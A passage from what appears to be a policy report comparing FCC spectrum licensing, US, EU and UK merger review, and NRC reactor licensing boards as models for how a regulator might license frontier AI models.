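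Applicants formally carried the burden of proof, but this requirement screened out almost nobody because the FCC was checking paperwork that could be copied. An AI law that requires developers to submit a written safety case would have the same weakness if nobody tested the model.

In its first auction, in July 1994, the FCC sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. By April 1996 auctions had brought in more than $20 billion. In a 1997 report to Congress, the FCC compared how long applicants had waited under comparative hearings, lotteries and auctions.

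| Method | Applicants in one example | Average wait for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 4 for Channel 10 in Miami | About two years |
| Lottery | Nearly 400,000 for 1,408 cellular licences | More than a year |
| Auction | 255 bidders for 493 licences in 1995–96 | Less than eight months |

The FCC was defending its auctions at the time, and the averages cover different kinds of licence. But the gap is large, and counting bids should take less time than comparing the merits of rival applicants.

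Bidders found ways to cheat in the FCC's spectrum auctions. In one that ended in January 1997, the phone company US West wanted the licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was number 378 on the FCC's list. It warned off a rival, McLeod, by bidding against it in two Iowa markets with amounts that ended in 378, and McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester. The Justice Department took action against three other bidders over similar codes, and the FCC later made bidders choose from preset amounts so that they could not put codes in their bids.

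The FCC held comparative hearings for broadcasters until the 1990s. In 1993 the appeals court in Washington struck down the agency's preference for owners who would run their own stations, because in 28 years the FCC had gathered no evidence that the preference did any good. In 1997 Congress extended auctions to most new commercial stations.

### What an auction cannot settle

An auction shows who will pay most for a frequency, but the FCC has always decided separately whether using it will harm anyone else, through power limits and interference rules. In early 2021, phone companies bid about $81 billion for frequencies close to those that aircraft use to measure their height above the ground. The FCC had concluded that an unused gap of 220 megahertz would protect the planes.

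The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, disagreed with the FCC about the risk to aircraft instruments. Late in 2021 it warned that some aircraft might be unable to land safely in poor visibility near the new transmitters. Verizon and AT&T postponed their launch twice, then limited transmissions near airports while airlines refitted their planes. The companies had bought the right to transmit, but their bids could not show whether the instruments would work or settle the disagreement between the two agencies.

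Coase proposed handling interference by defining each owner's rights clearly and letting the parties bargain or sue. That could work between a phone company and an airline, which can identify each other and pay for damage. It works much less well if the victims are strangers and the damage is greater than the company responsible could pay, as it might be after a catastrophic misuse of an AI model.

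Auctions also have little to offer AI regulation because there is no fixed number of licenses to sell. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but one developer's release does not prevent another's. Coase's criticism of vague standards still applies, though. A commission that decides whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk" has almost as much freedom as the commissioners had in Miami, unless the law says which tests count and what result is a failure.

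### NextWave against the FCC

The FCC created a different conflict when it lent buyers the money for their licences. It had reserved one block of mobile phone frequencies for small businesses, which could pay 10 per cent at the start and the rest over ten years. NextWave, a new company, won 63 of these licences in 1996 with bids of about $4.7 billion. The terms encouraged high bids, because a company that could not pay might hope to renegotiate or walk away.

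Prices for such licences then fell, and NextWave could not raise the money. It filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. A bankruptcy judge in New York cancelled most of the debt after deciding that the licences had been worth only about $1 billion when the company received them, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling. NextWave then found investors and offered to pay in full. The FCC replied in January 2000 that the licences had already been cancelled automatically when the company missed a payment deadline.

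The FCC sold the frequencies again in an auction that closed in January 2001, this time for almost $16 billion. Five months later the appeals court in Washington ruled that the cancellation was illegal, and in January 2003 the Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one. The Bankruptcy Code forbids the government to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because it has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can wipe out. The FCC argued that it had a valid regulatory reason for demanding payment on time, but Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that its motive did not matter.

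The dispute over the cancellation took three years, and the frequencies carried almost no calls from 1997 until larger companies bought them in 2004 and 2005. The judges did not have to consider how this harmed phone users, because the question before them was about debt. Their ruling would still let an agency revoke a bankrupt AI developer's licence because its model was dangerous, but an agency that revoked it over unpaid fees would probably lose, as the FCC did.

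The FCC had weakened its position by becoming a creditor. It wanted both payment and the frequencies in use, but got neither for several years.

### The President and the commissioners

No more than three of the FCC's five commissioners can belong to the same party. Gaffney (2025) told senators that the Communications Act has no clause on removing commissioners, but that lawyers generally understood that the President needed a good reason to dismiss one. When Congress passed the act in 1934, the Supreme Court had already ruled, in 1926, that Presidents could dismiss executive officers at will. The Court did not uphold job protection for members of the FTC until 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. For the next 90 years, the FCC's independence rested on that case and on custom.

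Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the agency was "not an independent agency, formally speaking." NOTUS's *The FCC Chair Says It's 'Not an Independent Agency'* reported that the FCC then removed the word "independent" from its website. Commissioner Olivia Trusty agreed with Carr. When senators asked Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, whether the FCC was independent, she replied, "Yes, and we should be," according to NewscastStudio's *What does it mean if the FCC isn't independent?* (2025). One critic quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Is the FCC an Independent Agency?* thought Carr would be wrong unless the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

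The court did so six months later in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority relied on the FTC's powers to write binding rules, judge cases in-house and sue companies. The FCC also writes rules and decides cases, and it grants licences, so the reasoning almost certainly covers it. The statute also has no clause that protects Gomez. Jacobson (2026), in *SCOTUS*, treated the decision as a warning to her.

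Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but used the FCC to illustrate his concern about presidential power. The FCC's power to license broadcasters "based on public convenience, interest, or necessity" now in effect belongs to the President, as do the powers of other commissions. Gorsuch asked whether a company that might survive an FCC investigation could also survive an FTC rule against its business practices and a prosecution for a new crime that financial regulators had created.

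Gorsuch's example was a threat Carr made in September 2025. After remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, Carr said that broadcasters could "find ways" to act or there would be additional work for the FCC. ABC suspended Kimmel within hours and brought him back the following week. The FCC had issued no order, so a court had nothing to review. Carr has defended the agency's investigations of broadcasters by citing the public interest standard (Michigan Public, 2025). That standard, which Congress adopted in 1927, still gives the chairman leverage over what stations broadcast.

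The FCC's quorum rule may protect Gomez better than any theory of independence. The commission needs three members present to vote, and it had only three at the time of the December hearing. Dismissing her then would have left it unable to vote until the Senate confirmed someone else. That protection ends once the President's party fills another seat.

Under the ruling, an AI commission's members could not be protected from removal, but the commission could still keep its powers. In earlier cases the Supreme Court struck out an unlawful protection clause and left the agency's other powers in place, and the *Slaughter* majority defended that approach. If Congress gave a commission the power to block AI models because it trusted the members to be independent, a court would probably remove their independence and leave the power in place. Congress would find it hard to take that power back because,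 as Gorsuch noted, a President could veto the attempt. Congress could instead provide in the original law that the blocking power ends if the protection is struck down, but then a court ruling might leave nobody able to stop a dangerous release.

The exception for the Federal Reserve will not help AI regulators much, because it depends on the Reserve's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and AI regulation has no such predecessor. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Reserve governor Lisa Cook kept her job for now by five votes to four.

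The majority was more permissive toward bodies that only gather information. It repeated an older distinction between suing people or giving them orders, which is executive power, and work of "an investigative and informative nature," which can count as help for Congress. An institute that tested AI models and reported the results to Congress could probably have members whom the President could not dismiss, but it could not stop a release itself.

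## Merger control in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the President can now dismiss at will, share merger review in the United States. Neither can stop a deal from closing without persuading a federal judge. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can forbid a merger themselves, and companies must go to court to overturn the decision. Authorities in all three jurisdictions reviewed Microsoft's purchase of the video game publisher Activision Blizzard in 2022 and 2023, and each jurisdiction reached a different result.

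### Three ways to review a deal

In the United States, companies must report deals above a certain size (about $130 million) and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. If the agencies demand more documents, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. If the government then goes to court, it has the burden of proof, but it only has to show that harm is probable, because the law bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition".

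The FTC can also try a merger case in-house, before an administrative law judge. That takes many months and does not stop the companies from closing the deal in the meantime. The FTC therefore usually asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction to block the deal until the in-house trial is over.

In the European Union, companies may not close a merger until the Commission approves it. If the Commission misses its deadline, the deal is treated as approved, much as a new medicine was under the 1938 drug law. The Commission can suspend the deadline while it waits for documents. To prohibit a deal, it must show that harm to competition is "more likely than not," a standard the EU's highest court confirmed in 2023, according to Bavasso, Buckland and Tagliavini's *Highest EU Court Reinforces Merger Control in Telco Sector and Beyond* (2023).

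British law does not require companies to notify the CMA of a merger, but the authority can still open an investigation and order the businesses to stay separate while it investigates. It did this in October 2026, when it told BT not to combine its operations with those of TalkTalk, a smaller broadband company BT was rescuing, as Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe* reports.

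| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Compulsory for large deals | Compulsory for large deals | Voluntary |
| First stage | 30 days | 25 working days | 40 working days |
| In-depth stage | Until 30 days after the companies supply the documents | 90 to 125 working days | 24 to 32 weeks |
| Who can forbid the deal | A federal judge | The Commission | A panel of CMA members |
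| Who goes to court | The government, before the deal closes | The companies, after a prohibition | The companies, after a prohibition |

The British expert panel makes binding decisions. Its members are mostly part-time specialists from law, economics and business, and full-time CMA staff gather the evidence. Companies can challenge a decision at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but only by judicial review.

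### Microsoft and Activision

Microsoft announced on 18 January 2022 that it would pay $68.7 billion for Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, one of the best-selling video games in the world. Regulators mainly worried that Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, might keep Call of Duty off Sony's rival PlayStation, and that it might withhold Activision's games from competing cloud gaming services, which run games on remote servers and stream them to players' phones or computers.

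All three bodies eventually dismissed the first worry. In its provisional findings of February 2023, the CMA said that the deal could harm console players, but its panel withdrew this in March after further analysis showed that Microsoft would lose money by making the game exclusive. The Commission noted that European players bought four PlayStations for every Xbox, so Microsoft had a strong reason to keep selling to PlayStation owners. In the American case, Microsoft's economist criticised the model behind the FTC's forecast, and the FTC never answered him in court. The CMA had to publish its provisional findings and invite replies, so its panel corrected itself before any judge was involved.

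The disagreement was about cloud gaming. The CMA ruled first, on 26 April 2023, the last day the law allowed. Its *Anticipated acquisition by Microsoft of Activision Blizzard, Inc* (2023) estimated that Microsoft already had 60 to 70 per cent of cloud gaming worldwide. Microsoft also owned Windows and a global network of data centres. The panel found that Microsoft would profit from keeping Activision's games to itself, and that even a moderate gain in strength could substantially reduce competition in such a young market.

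Microsoft had offered to license the games to certain cloud services for ten years. The panel rejected this because the offer did not cover every kind of service, would be hard to monitor and might not suit a fast-changing market. It prohibited the purchase.

On 15 May the Commission approved Microsoft's acquisition of Activision Blizzard. According to the European Commission's *Mergers* (2023), officials agreed with the CMA that the deal would harm competition in cloud gaming, though they noted that streaming made up only about 1 per cent of global game distribution. But they accepted Microsoft's ten-year promise that European players could stream any Activision game they had bought, free of charge, on any cloud service. An independent trustee would check that Microsoft kept the promise. Video Games Chronicle's *The European Commission has cleared Microsoft's acquisition of Activision Blizzard*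 reported that Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, criticised the decision, saying that it let Microsoft set the terms for the market.

The American case took longest to reach a judge. The FTC received notice of the deal on 1 February 2022, collected nearly three million documents and opened an in-house case on 8 December, with a trial due in August 2023. It did not ask for an injunction until 12 June 2023, when it said that Microsoft might close the acquisition within days. Under the purchase agreement, either company could terminate the deal after 18 July, and Microsoft might then have owed Activision $3 billion.

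Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard five days of evidence and refused the injunction on 10 July, four weeks after the FTC filed. She concluded in *Federal Trade Commission v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2023) that the deal would "enhance, not lessen" competition in cloud gaming.

The court ruled quickly, but its decision came more than 17 months after the companies had notified the FTC. The CMA took less than ten months from opening its investigation, and the Commission took about seven and a half months from formal notification. The American process was slower partly because of choices the FTC made.

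### What each body knew about cloud gaming

The three decision-makers had much the same facts, but they disagreed partly about what Activision would have done if Microsoft had not bought it. Activision's games were not on any cloud service in 2023. Its chief executive, Bobby Kotick, testified that he had no plans to change that, and Corley noted that the company had withdrawn Call of Duty from one service after a trial. The CMA thought the evidence showed that an independent Activision would start streaming its games in the foreseeable future. If Kotick was right, the merger would not deprive rival services of any games they would otherwise have had. Kotick was not a neutral witness, because he wanted the $68.7 billion sale to go through, but Activision's past conduct supported his testimony.

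Corley and the CMA also treated Microsoft's promises differently. After the FTC opened its case, Microsoft signed ten-year contracts to supply Activision games to five cloud services. Corley treated the contracts as existing facts when predicting how the merger would affect the market. The CMA, which knew of three of them, considered whether they would bring reliable benefits that resulted from the merger, and mostly thought they would not.

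The FTC also lacked data. Its economist testified that cloud gaming was too new for him to estimate its effects reliably, and he did not model it. Corley held this against the FTC, which offered "no quantitative evidence" that an independent Activision would have licensed its games. At this stage the FTC only had to raise serious questions about the merger, which sounds easier than showing that harm was likely, as the CMA had to. Yet the FTC lost and the CMA did not, so the wording of the standard seems to have mattered less than who applied it. An agency that must convince a judge needs evidence that withstands an opposing expert's criticism, whereas one that decides its own cases can act on documents and market shares.

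Later events have not settled who was right. The CMA had predicted that Microsoft would raise the price of Game Pass, its subscription service, once it included Activision's games. Microsoft's economist had told Corley that adding the games would lower costs for many players and harm none. The top tier cost $14.99 a month according to Corley's opinion, and Microsoft raised the price to $29.99 in October 2025. The increase seems to support the CMA's prediction, but the price might have risen anyway, and the increase is weak evidence about competition among cloud services.

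The ruling in California left Britain as the only serious obstacle. Microsoft had appealed against the CMA's prohibition, and a hearing was due on 28 July. The two sides reportedly asked the tribunal to pause the case while they talked, according to Davis Polk's *District court denies FTC's bid to halt Microsoft/Activision deal* (2023). The companies extended their deadline by three months. On 22 August Microsoft proposed a new deal in which the French publisher Ubisoft would buy the cloud streaming rights outside Europe to all Activision games released over the next 15 years. The CMA formally banned the original deal the same day. It approved the new one on 13 October, and Microsoft completed the purchase within hours.

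The CMA, the only authority still able to block Microsoft's deal, obtained a concession that neither the FTC nor the Commission had won. It made this point in *Microsoft concession a gamechanger that will promote competition* and complained that Microsoft could have restructured the deal much earlier. Whether the concession was worth the extra months depends on how much cloud gaming grows.

The FTC appealed against Corley's ruling, but the Ninth Circuit refused to halt the deal in the meantime. It upheld the ruling in *FTC v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) on 7 May 2025, almost 19 months after Microsoft had taken over Activision. The FTC dropped its in-house case two weeks later, as Thurrott's *FTC Finally Drops Bid to Unwind Microsoft Acquisition of Activision Blizzard* (2025) reports. Corley had refused the injunction partly because the in-house trial was due to begin in a few weeks, but that trial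 never took place.

### Ten years of CK Telecoms

In Europe it is usually the companies that get a court ruling too late, whether they win or lose. On 11 May 2016 the Commission blocked the mobile phone company Three from buying its British rival O2 for about £10 billion. The purchase would have cut the number of national networks from four to three. Three's owner, a Hong Kong group now called CK Hutchison, sued under the name of its subsidiary CK Telecoms.

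The EU's General Court annulled the prohibition on 28 May 2020. It held that the Commission had to show a strong probability of harm and had not done so. The ruling came too late to be of much use, because O2 was already planning to merge with the cable company Virgin Media (International Institute of Communications, *Comment*, 2020).

The Commission appealed, and on 13 July 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the annulment. It sent the case back, holding that the lower court had demanded too much proof. Clifford Chance thought the judgment restored the Commission's wide discretion to block such mergers (*The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms Judgment*, 2023), whereas Chillin'Competition argued that the principles of court review had hardly changed (*Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms*, 2023).

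The case was still before the General Court in June 2026. *EU court explores need to rule on abandoned O2-Three merger in UK* (Crofts, 2026) reports that CK Hutchison argued that other telecoms mergers depended on the outcome. The Commission replied that the deal had been abandoned and that Britain had left the EU. O2 had joined Virgin Media in 2021, and Three had merged with Vodafone in 2025 after the CMA accepted promises about investment and prices, a kind of remedy it had refused from Microsoft.

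Ten years is extreme, but ordinary cases are slow too. The Commission blocked the travel company Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli in September 2023. The General Court upheld that decision on 9 September 2026, and a further appeal is possible, according to Schrepel's *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (2026).

The American appeal in the Microsoft case was as ineffective as these European ones. In practice the first ruling settled each deal, because companies rarely keep a merger agreement alive for years and agencies rarely break up a merger that has already closed. Requiring one side to go to court first mainly determines who makes that first ruling.

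### Who should have to go to court

The best argument for the American design is that a court tests the agency's evidence while its ruling can still affect the merger. The FTC had investigated for almost a year, yet the judge rejected its economist's forecast for consoles after a one-week hearing. Officials who expect such a hearing have a reason to drop weak cases. The judge also has no earlier position to defend, whereas under the European design the same officials may investigate, accuse and decide.

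But late court rulings can still discipline an agency. In 2002 the General Court annulled three of the Commission's merger prohibitions within five months. Although the rulings came too late for the companies that had won them, they improved later decisions. The Commission responded by appointing a chief economist, whose staff now challenge the teams handling each case.

Critics of the American design argue that it asks too much of the agency too early. The *Quick Take* by the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that favours stricter merger control, said that Corley should have let the FTC finish its own review. The criticism has some merit. The hearing was meant to decide only whether to pause the deal during the in-house trial, but the deal's termination date was eight days away, so her ruling in effect decided the case. The deadline helped Microsoft, because judges hesitate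 to grant an order that may end a deal. A generalist judge may also be more comfortable with a harm that economists can measure than with one in a market that barely exists. Anthropic's draft bill, which also relies on court orders, would raise the same difficulty for risks that nobody has yet observed.

An agency that can forbid a deal without going to court also has more bargaining power. Suppose a merger is worth $1 billion to the companies and the agency wants concessions. If the agency must sue and has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the companies should give up at most about $400 million to avoid the fight, ignoring legal costs. If the agency can prohibit the deal itself, and any appeal would take years, they should be willing to give up almost the full $1 billion. The Commission's record is consistent with this reasoning. Of roughly 9,000 deals notified between 1990 and 2023, it prohibited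 about 30 and approved more than 400 on conditions.

It is difficult to measure how much having to go to court affects an agency's merger decisions. In a 2010 article in the *Review of Industrial Organization*, the economists Mats Bergman, Malcolm Coate and colleagues used statistical models of EU and US merger investigations to estimate how each side would have treated comparable deals. They found the EU tougher on average, especially on mergers that would create a dominant company with a moderate market share, while the United States was tougher on some other kinds. This is consistent with the theory that an agency blocks more mergers when it doesn't have to go to court. But the two sides also had different laws and ideas about which mergers do harm, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the court requirement.

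The European design also depends more on the agency's independence, because an official who yields to political pressure can decide a case without a judge's approval. In the Microsoft case, Cardell said that the CMA decided "free from political influence." In January 2025, however, British ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business.

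Ministers can also intervene openly in some deals on public interest grounds. In November 2026 the culture secretary did so over Sky's plan to buy ITV's broadcasting and streaming business, citing the need for a variety of media owners, according to Law360's *Gov't To Probe Sky's £1.6B ITV Buy Over Public Interest*. In October the government had let BT's rescue of TalkTalk go ahead while the CMA was still examining it. Law360's *Virgin Media Owners Ask CMA To Revisit UK Fiber Biz Deal* reports that Virgin Media O2's owners then asked the CMA to reconsider its objection to their own $2.7 billion purchase.

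## Nuclear licensing boards that mix lawyers and scientists

A company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a reactor in the United States. If outsiders raise a serious objection, an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears the dispute. The United States has used these boards since 1962. They resemble Britain's merger panels, which decide cases that staff of the same authority have investigated, except that most board members are scientists or engineers.

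### Who sits on a board

According to the NRC, a board ordinarily has three members: a lawyer who knows how to run hearings and two experts in subjects relevant to the dispute. The law is looser than this practice, since the U.S. Code's *Atomic safety and licensing boards; establishment; membership; functions; compensation* requires only that the other two members have "such technical or other qualifications as the Commission deems appropriate."

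Board members are NRC employees. The commissioners appoint them and can overturn their decisions. The NRC staff who reviewed the application are a party to the hearing, and the company has the burden of proof.

Objectors normally have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must show that the reactor could affect them, and living within 50 miles of a large reactor has usually been enough. They must also make a specific objection, called a contention, and the board rules only on the contentions it admits. NRC staff review the whole application, and a separate panel of specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, publishes its own advice on safety.

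Boards have sometimes ruled against powerful parties. In January 1984 one refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it did not trust the contractors' quality checks. It approved the plant that October, after an appeal panel ordered more hearings. In 2010 another board refused to let the Department of Energy withdraw its application for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, which President Obama wanted to abandon. The commissioners split evenly on whether to reverse that ruling, but told the board to wind up the case anyway because money was running out.

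### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they lacked enough information to be sure it could run there safely.

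*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) reports that the AEC's chairman then told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, although the agency was still reviewing the application. The AEC refused to give Michigan the advisers' report, and in August it approved construction by three votes to one.

Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent, requiring it to publish its reports and ordering a public hearing on every reactor, even when nobody objected. The AEC disliked these changes but limited its opposition because the same bill capped the industry's liability for accidents. The compulsory hearings soon became a formality. In 1962 Congress restricted them to the construction stage and authorised the licensing boards.

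A union leader who opposed Fermi 1 had warned that once its owners had spent $40 million, the AEC might let the reactor run even if it was unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the AEC could leave some safety questions open until the reactor was ready to operate. Fermi 1 started up, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

In hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own scientists expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems that the agency had defended in public. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving licensing to the new NRC and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The oil crisis had also persuaded Congress that the country needed a single agency for energy research.

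Many of the AEC's regulators moved to the NRC and kept their old attitudes. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that the AEC's habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. The Commerce Department, which would act against dangerous AI models under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, has a similar conflict because its job includes promoting American industry.

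### One licence from application to approval

In March 2008 Southern Nuclear applied for a licence to build and run two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. Five non-profit groups asked for a hearing that November and filed three contentions. A licensing board admitted one, about storing low-level radioactive waste, and dismissed it in May 2010 without a full hearing.

The staff did not finish their safety review until August 2011. The commissioners held the compulsory hearing over two days in September and approved the licence in February 2012 by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding promise that the plant would adopt the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

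The board's work probably didn't delay the licence, because it ended more than a year before the staff's review did. The compulsory hearing probably accounts for some of the six months between the end of the review and the licence, but the NRC also had to approve changes to the reactor's design, which it did in December 2011. According to Third Way's *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings*, Idaho National Laboratory estimated that dropping the compulsory hearing would speed up approvals by four to seven months. Bowen and colleagues, one of whom is a former NRC chairman, also want to abolish the hearing, because the technical review is over by the time it takes place.

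Licensing took nearly four years, but construction took much longer. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.

### How much delay the hearings cause

The best evidence on hearings comes from the 1970s, when the NRC was handling dozens of applications. In *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, Ehrlich (1979) examined 24 projects that received construction permits between mid-1975 and the end of 1977. On average they took ten months longer than the NRC's 21-month target. Public hearings or interventions contributed to the delay in six of them, while questions about safety and the environment were the most common cause.

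Ehrlich, who worked for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that each of these two causes led to an average delay of about six months. The figures overlap because an objection can also lengthen the staff's review. Delays after construction began were longer, averaging 26 months across 84 reactors. About 80 per cent of that delay came from the private sector, mainly because demand for electricity had fallen or utilities could not raise money.

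In *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, Cohen studied 116 reactors whose owners applied between 1966 and 1974. She estimated how much longer licensing took when objectors raised each type of issue, adjusting for the application year.

| Issue raised | Estimated effect on licensing time (months) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and emergency cooling | +11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality assurance, security and evacuation plans | +7.1 | 3.2 |
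| Form of the environmental review | +6.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety in normal operation | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| Technical environmental questions | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Complaints about procedure | −3.7 | 2.9 |

Cases with complaints about procedure took no longer than others, which suggests that objectors did not cause delay mainly through legal manoeuvres. Accident issues were associated with the longest delays, even though the boards ruled that all 18 of those Cohen counted were too general to settle in a single licensing case. Her explanation is that the NRC was itself unsure about accidents and so reviewed these cases more carefully.

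Objectors may also have raised the issue of accidents mostly at plants that would have taken longer to license anyway, so the hearings may not have caused all 11 extra months. Still, the doubts about accidents were reasonable. The reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, the month Ehrlich's paper appeared.

The agency itself also caused delays. Nobody contested the Forked River plant in New Jersey, but its licence took 37 months, largely because the agency needed 26 months to assemble a board. More recently, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) argued that many of the longest steps result from the NRC's own choices about procedure, such as the format of hearings.

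### How closely judges should examine the science

The losing party in a licensing case can go to a federal appeals court. In the 1970s two judges on the appeals court in Washington, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how courts should handle technical evidence. Their best-known exchange was in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), in which makers of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order to reduce the lead in petrol. The court upheld the order five to four, with both men in the majority.

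Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to insist on procedures that would expose an agency's reasoning to criticism from scientists and the public. Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to check whether decisions were reasonable, so they had to learn enough science to do so. He had earlier suggested giving judges scientific aides. Britain's wiretap commissioners can now similarly consult a Technology Advisory Panel.

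Both approaches have weaknesses, since an agency can follow every procedure and still reach a bad decision, and a judge who studies the evidence may misunderstand it.

Four months after *Ethyl*, Bazelon applied his approach to nuclear power. The AEC had written a general rule on how licensing boards should count the environmental effects of nuclear waste. The public could comment and speak at a hearing but could not cross-examine the agency's witnesses. Bazelon's panel struck down part of the rule because these procedures had not tested the evidence properly. Cohen notes that the NRC then stopped issuing licences for three months.

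In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to none. Justice Rehnquist wrote that judges may not normally demand more procedure than Congress or the agency has required. He reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies would hold something like a full trial every time to be safe. The ruling ended Bazelon's approach for most cases, but judges could still ask, as Leventhal did, whether the evidence supported an agency's decision.

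*Baltimore Gas* (1983) addressed how closely courts should review the NRC's technical judgments, and concerned a later version of the same waste rule. The NRC had told licensing boards to assume that permanent waste storage would release no radiation into the environment. The appeals court rejected this, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it because the NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainty. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing a prediction at the frontiers of science must generally be "at its most deferential." The United States still has no permanent storage site for this waste, so nobody has been able to test the assumption.

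Later that month the same justices ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by scrapping a car safety rule without explaining why it had rejected airbags. So an agency may win a case about a question nobody can answer yet, but it has to give its reasons.

*Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The majority relied on a 1946 law that requires courts to decide legal questions themselves. *Loper Bright* left in place that law's more lenient tests for an agency's factual findings and policy choices, so courts still defer to scientific predictions under *Baltimore Gas*. Congress can also expressly leave a judgement to an agency, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" limits.

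The line between law and science is not always clear. In her dissent, Justice Kagan asked who should decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the drug laws. Under an AI statute, a judge would decide what "catastrophic risk" means, while the agency would keep its leeway to decide whether a model's test results showed such a risk. A developer that expected to lose on the test results would have a reason to argue about definitions instead.

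Boards can also affect who gets into court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a licence for storing nuclear waste in west Texas. The justices held, six to three, that neither the state nor a local landowning company could sue because neither had been a party to the licensing case. Texas had only sent in comments, and the NRC had refused to admit the company. Outsiders whom the NRC turns away can appeal against that refusal but cannot challenge the licence itself.

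### Fixed deadlines and the rules of 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. According to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the agency must decide within 18 months on a new reactor and within a year on the continued operation of an existing one. In 2024 Congress had already set a 25-month limit for certain applications. The order also directs the NRC to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, which partly restores the AEC's conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

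The order calls for caps on the hourly fees the NRC can charge, so delay costs the agency money, as it does the FDA. A company does not get a licence automatically if the NRC misses a deadline. The NRC interprets the deadlines for approval as applying only to applications that meet its requirements.

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. The statute gave Hanson the same job protection as FTC members, but that protection probably did not survive *Trump v. Slaughter*. The commissioners who review the boards' rulings could now lose their jobs for displeasing the President.

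The NRC has since issued several rules. One, in force since May 2026, gives it more flexibility in how it runs the compulsory hearings. Another, from October, lets companies rely on earlier approvals of their designs by the Energy or Defense Departments. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* that lawmakers and other organisations had raised concerns about the faster licensing process.

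The rule that most affects the boards covers contested hearings. Most cases should take about a year, according to the agency's announcement in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Boards used to wait for the staff to finish their review before hearing evidence, but will now start as soon as practicable after admitting a contention.

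Running the hearing and the review in parallel should save time, but objectors may have to argue their case before seeing the staff's final conclusions. Under the NRC's March proposal, they could raise new points later, but any raised after a set date would have to meet a stricter test. If delay still comes mainly from unresolved safety questions, as it did in the 1970s, shorter hearings will save little time unless the staff also answer those questions sooner.

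The March proposal kept the boards because of their independence and legal and technical expertise. It also required organisations to hire a lawyer, on the grounds that non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedure. Cohen describes a 1974 case that gives this some support, in which a group without a lawyer lost the chance to present its evidence on radiation because it did not know the rules. But a full intervention cost hundreds of thousands of dollars even then, and a local group that cannot afford a lawyer might now have to stay out.

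In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Ehrlich estimated in 1979 that ending the committee's compulsory reviews would save two or three months without lowering safety standards. The committee would presumably still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1, but it might not review a familiar design with an unnoticed flaw.

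## What a gatekeeper would have to judge in a frontier AI model

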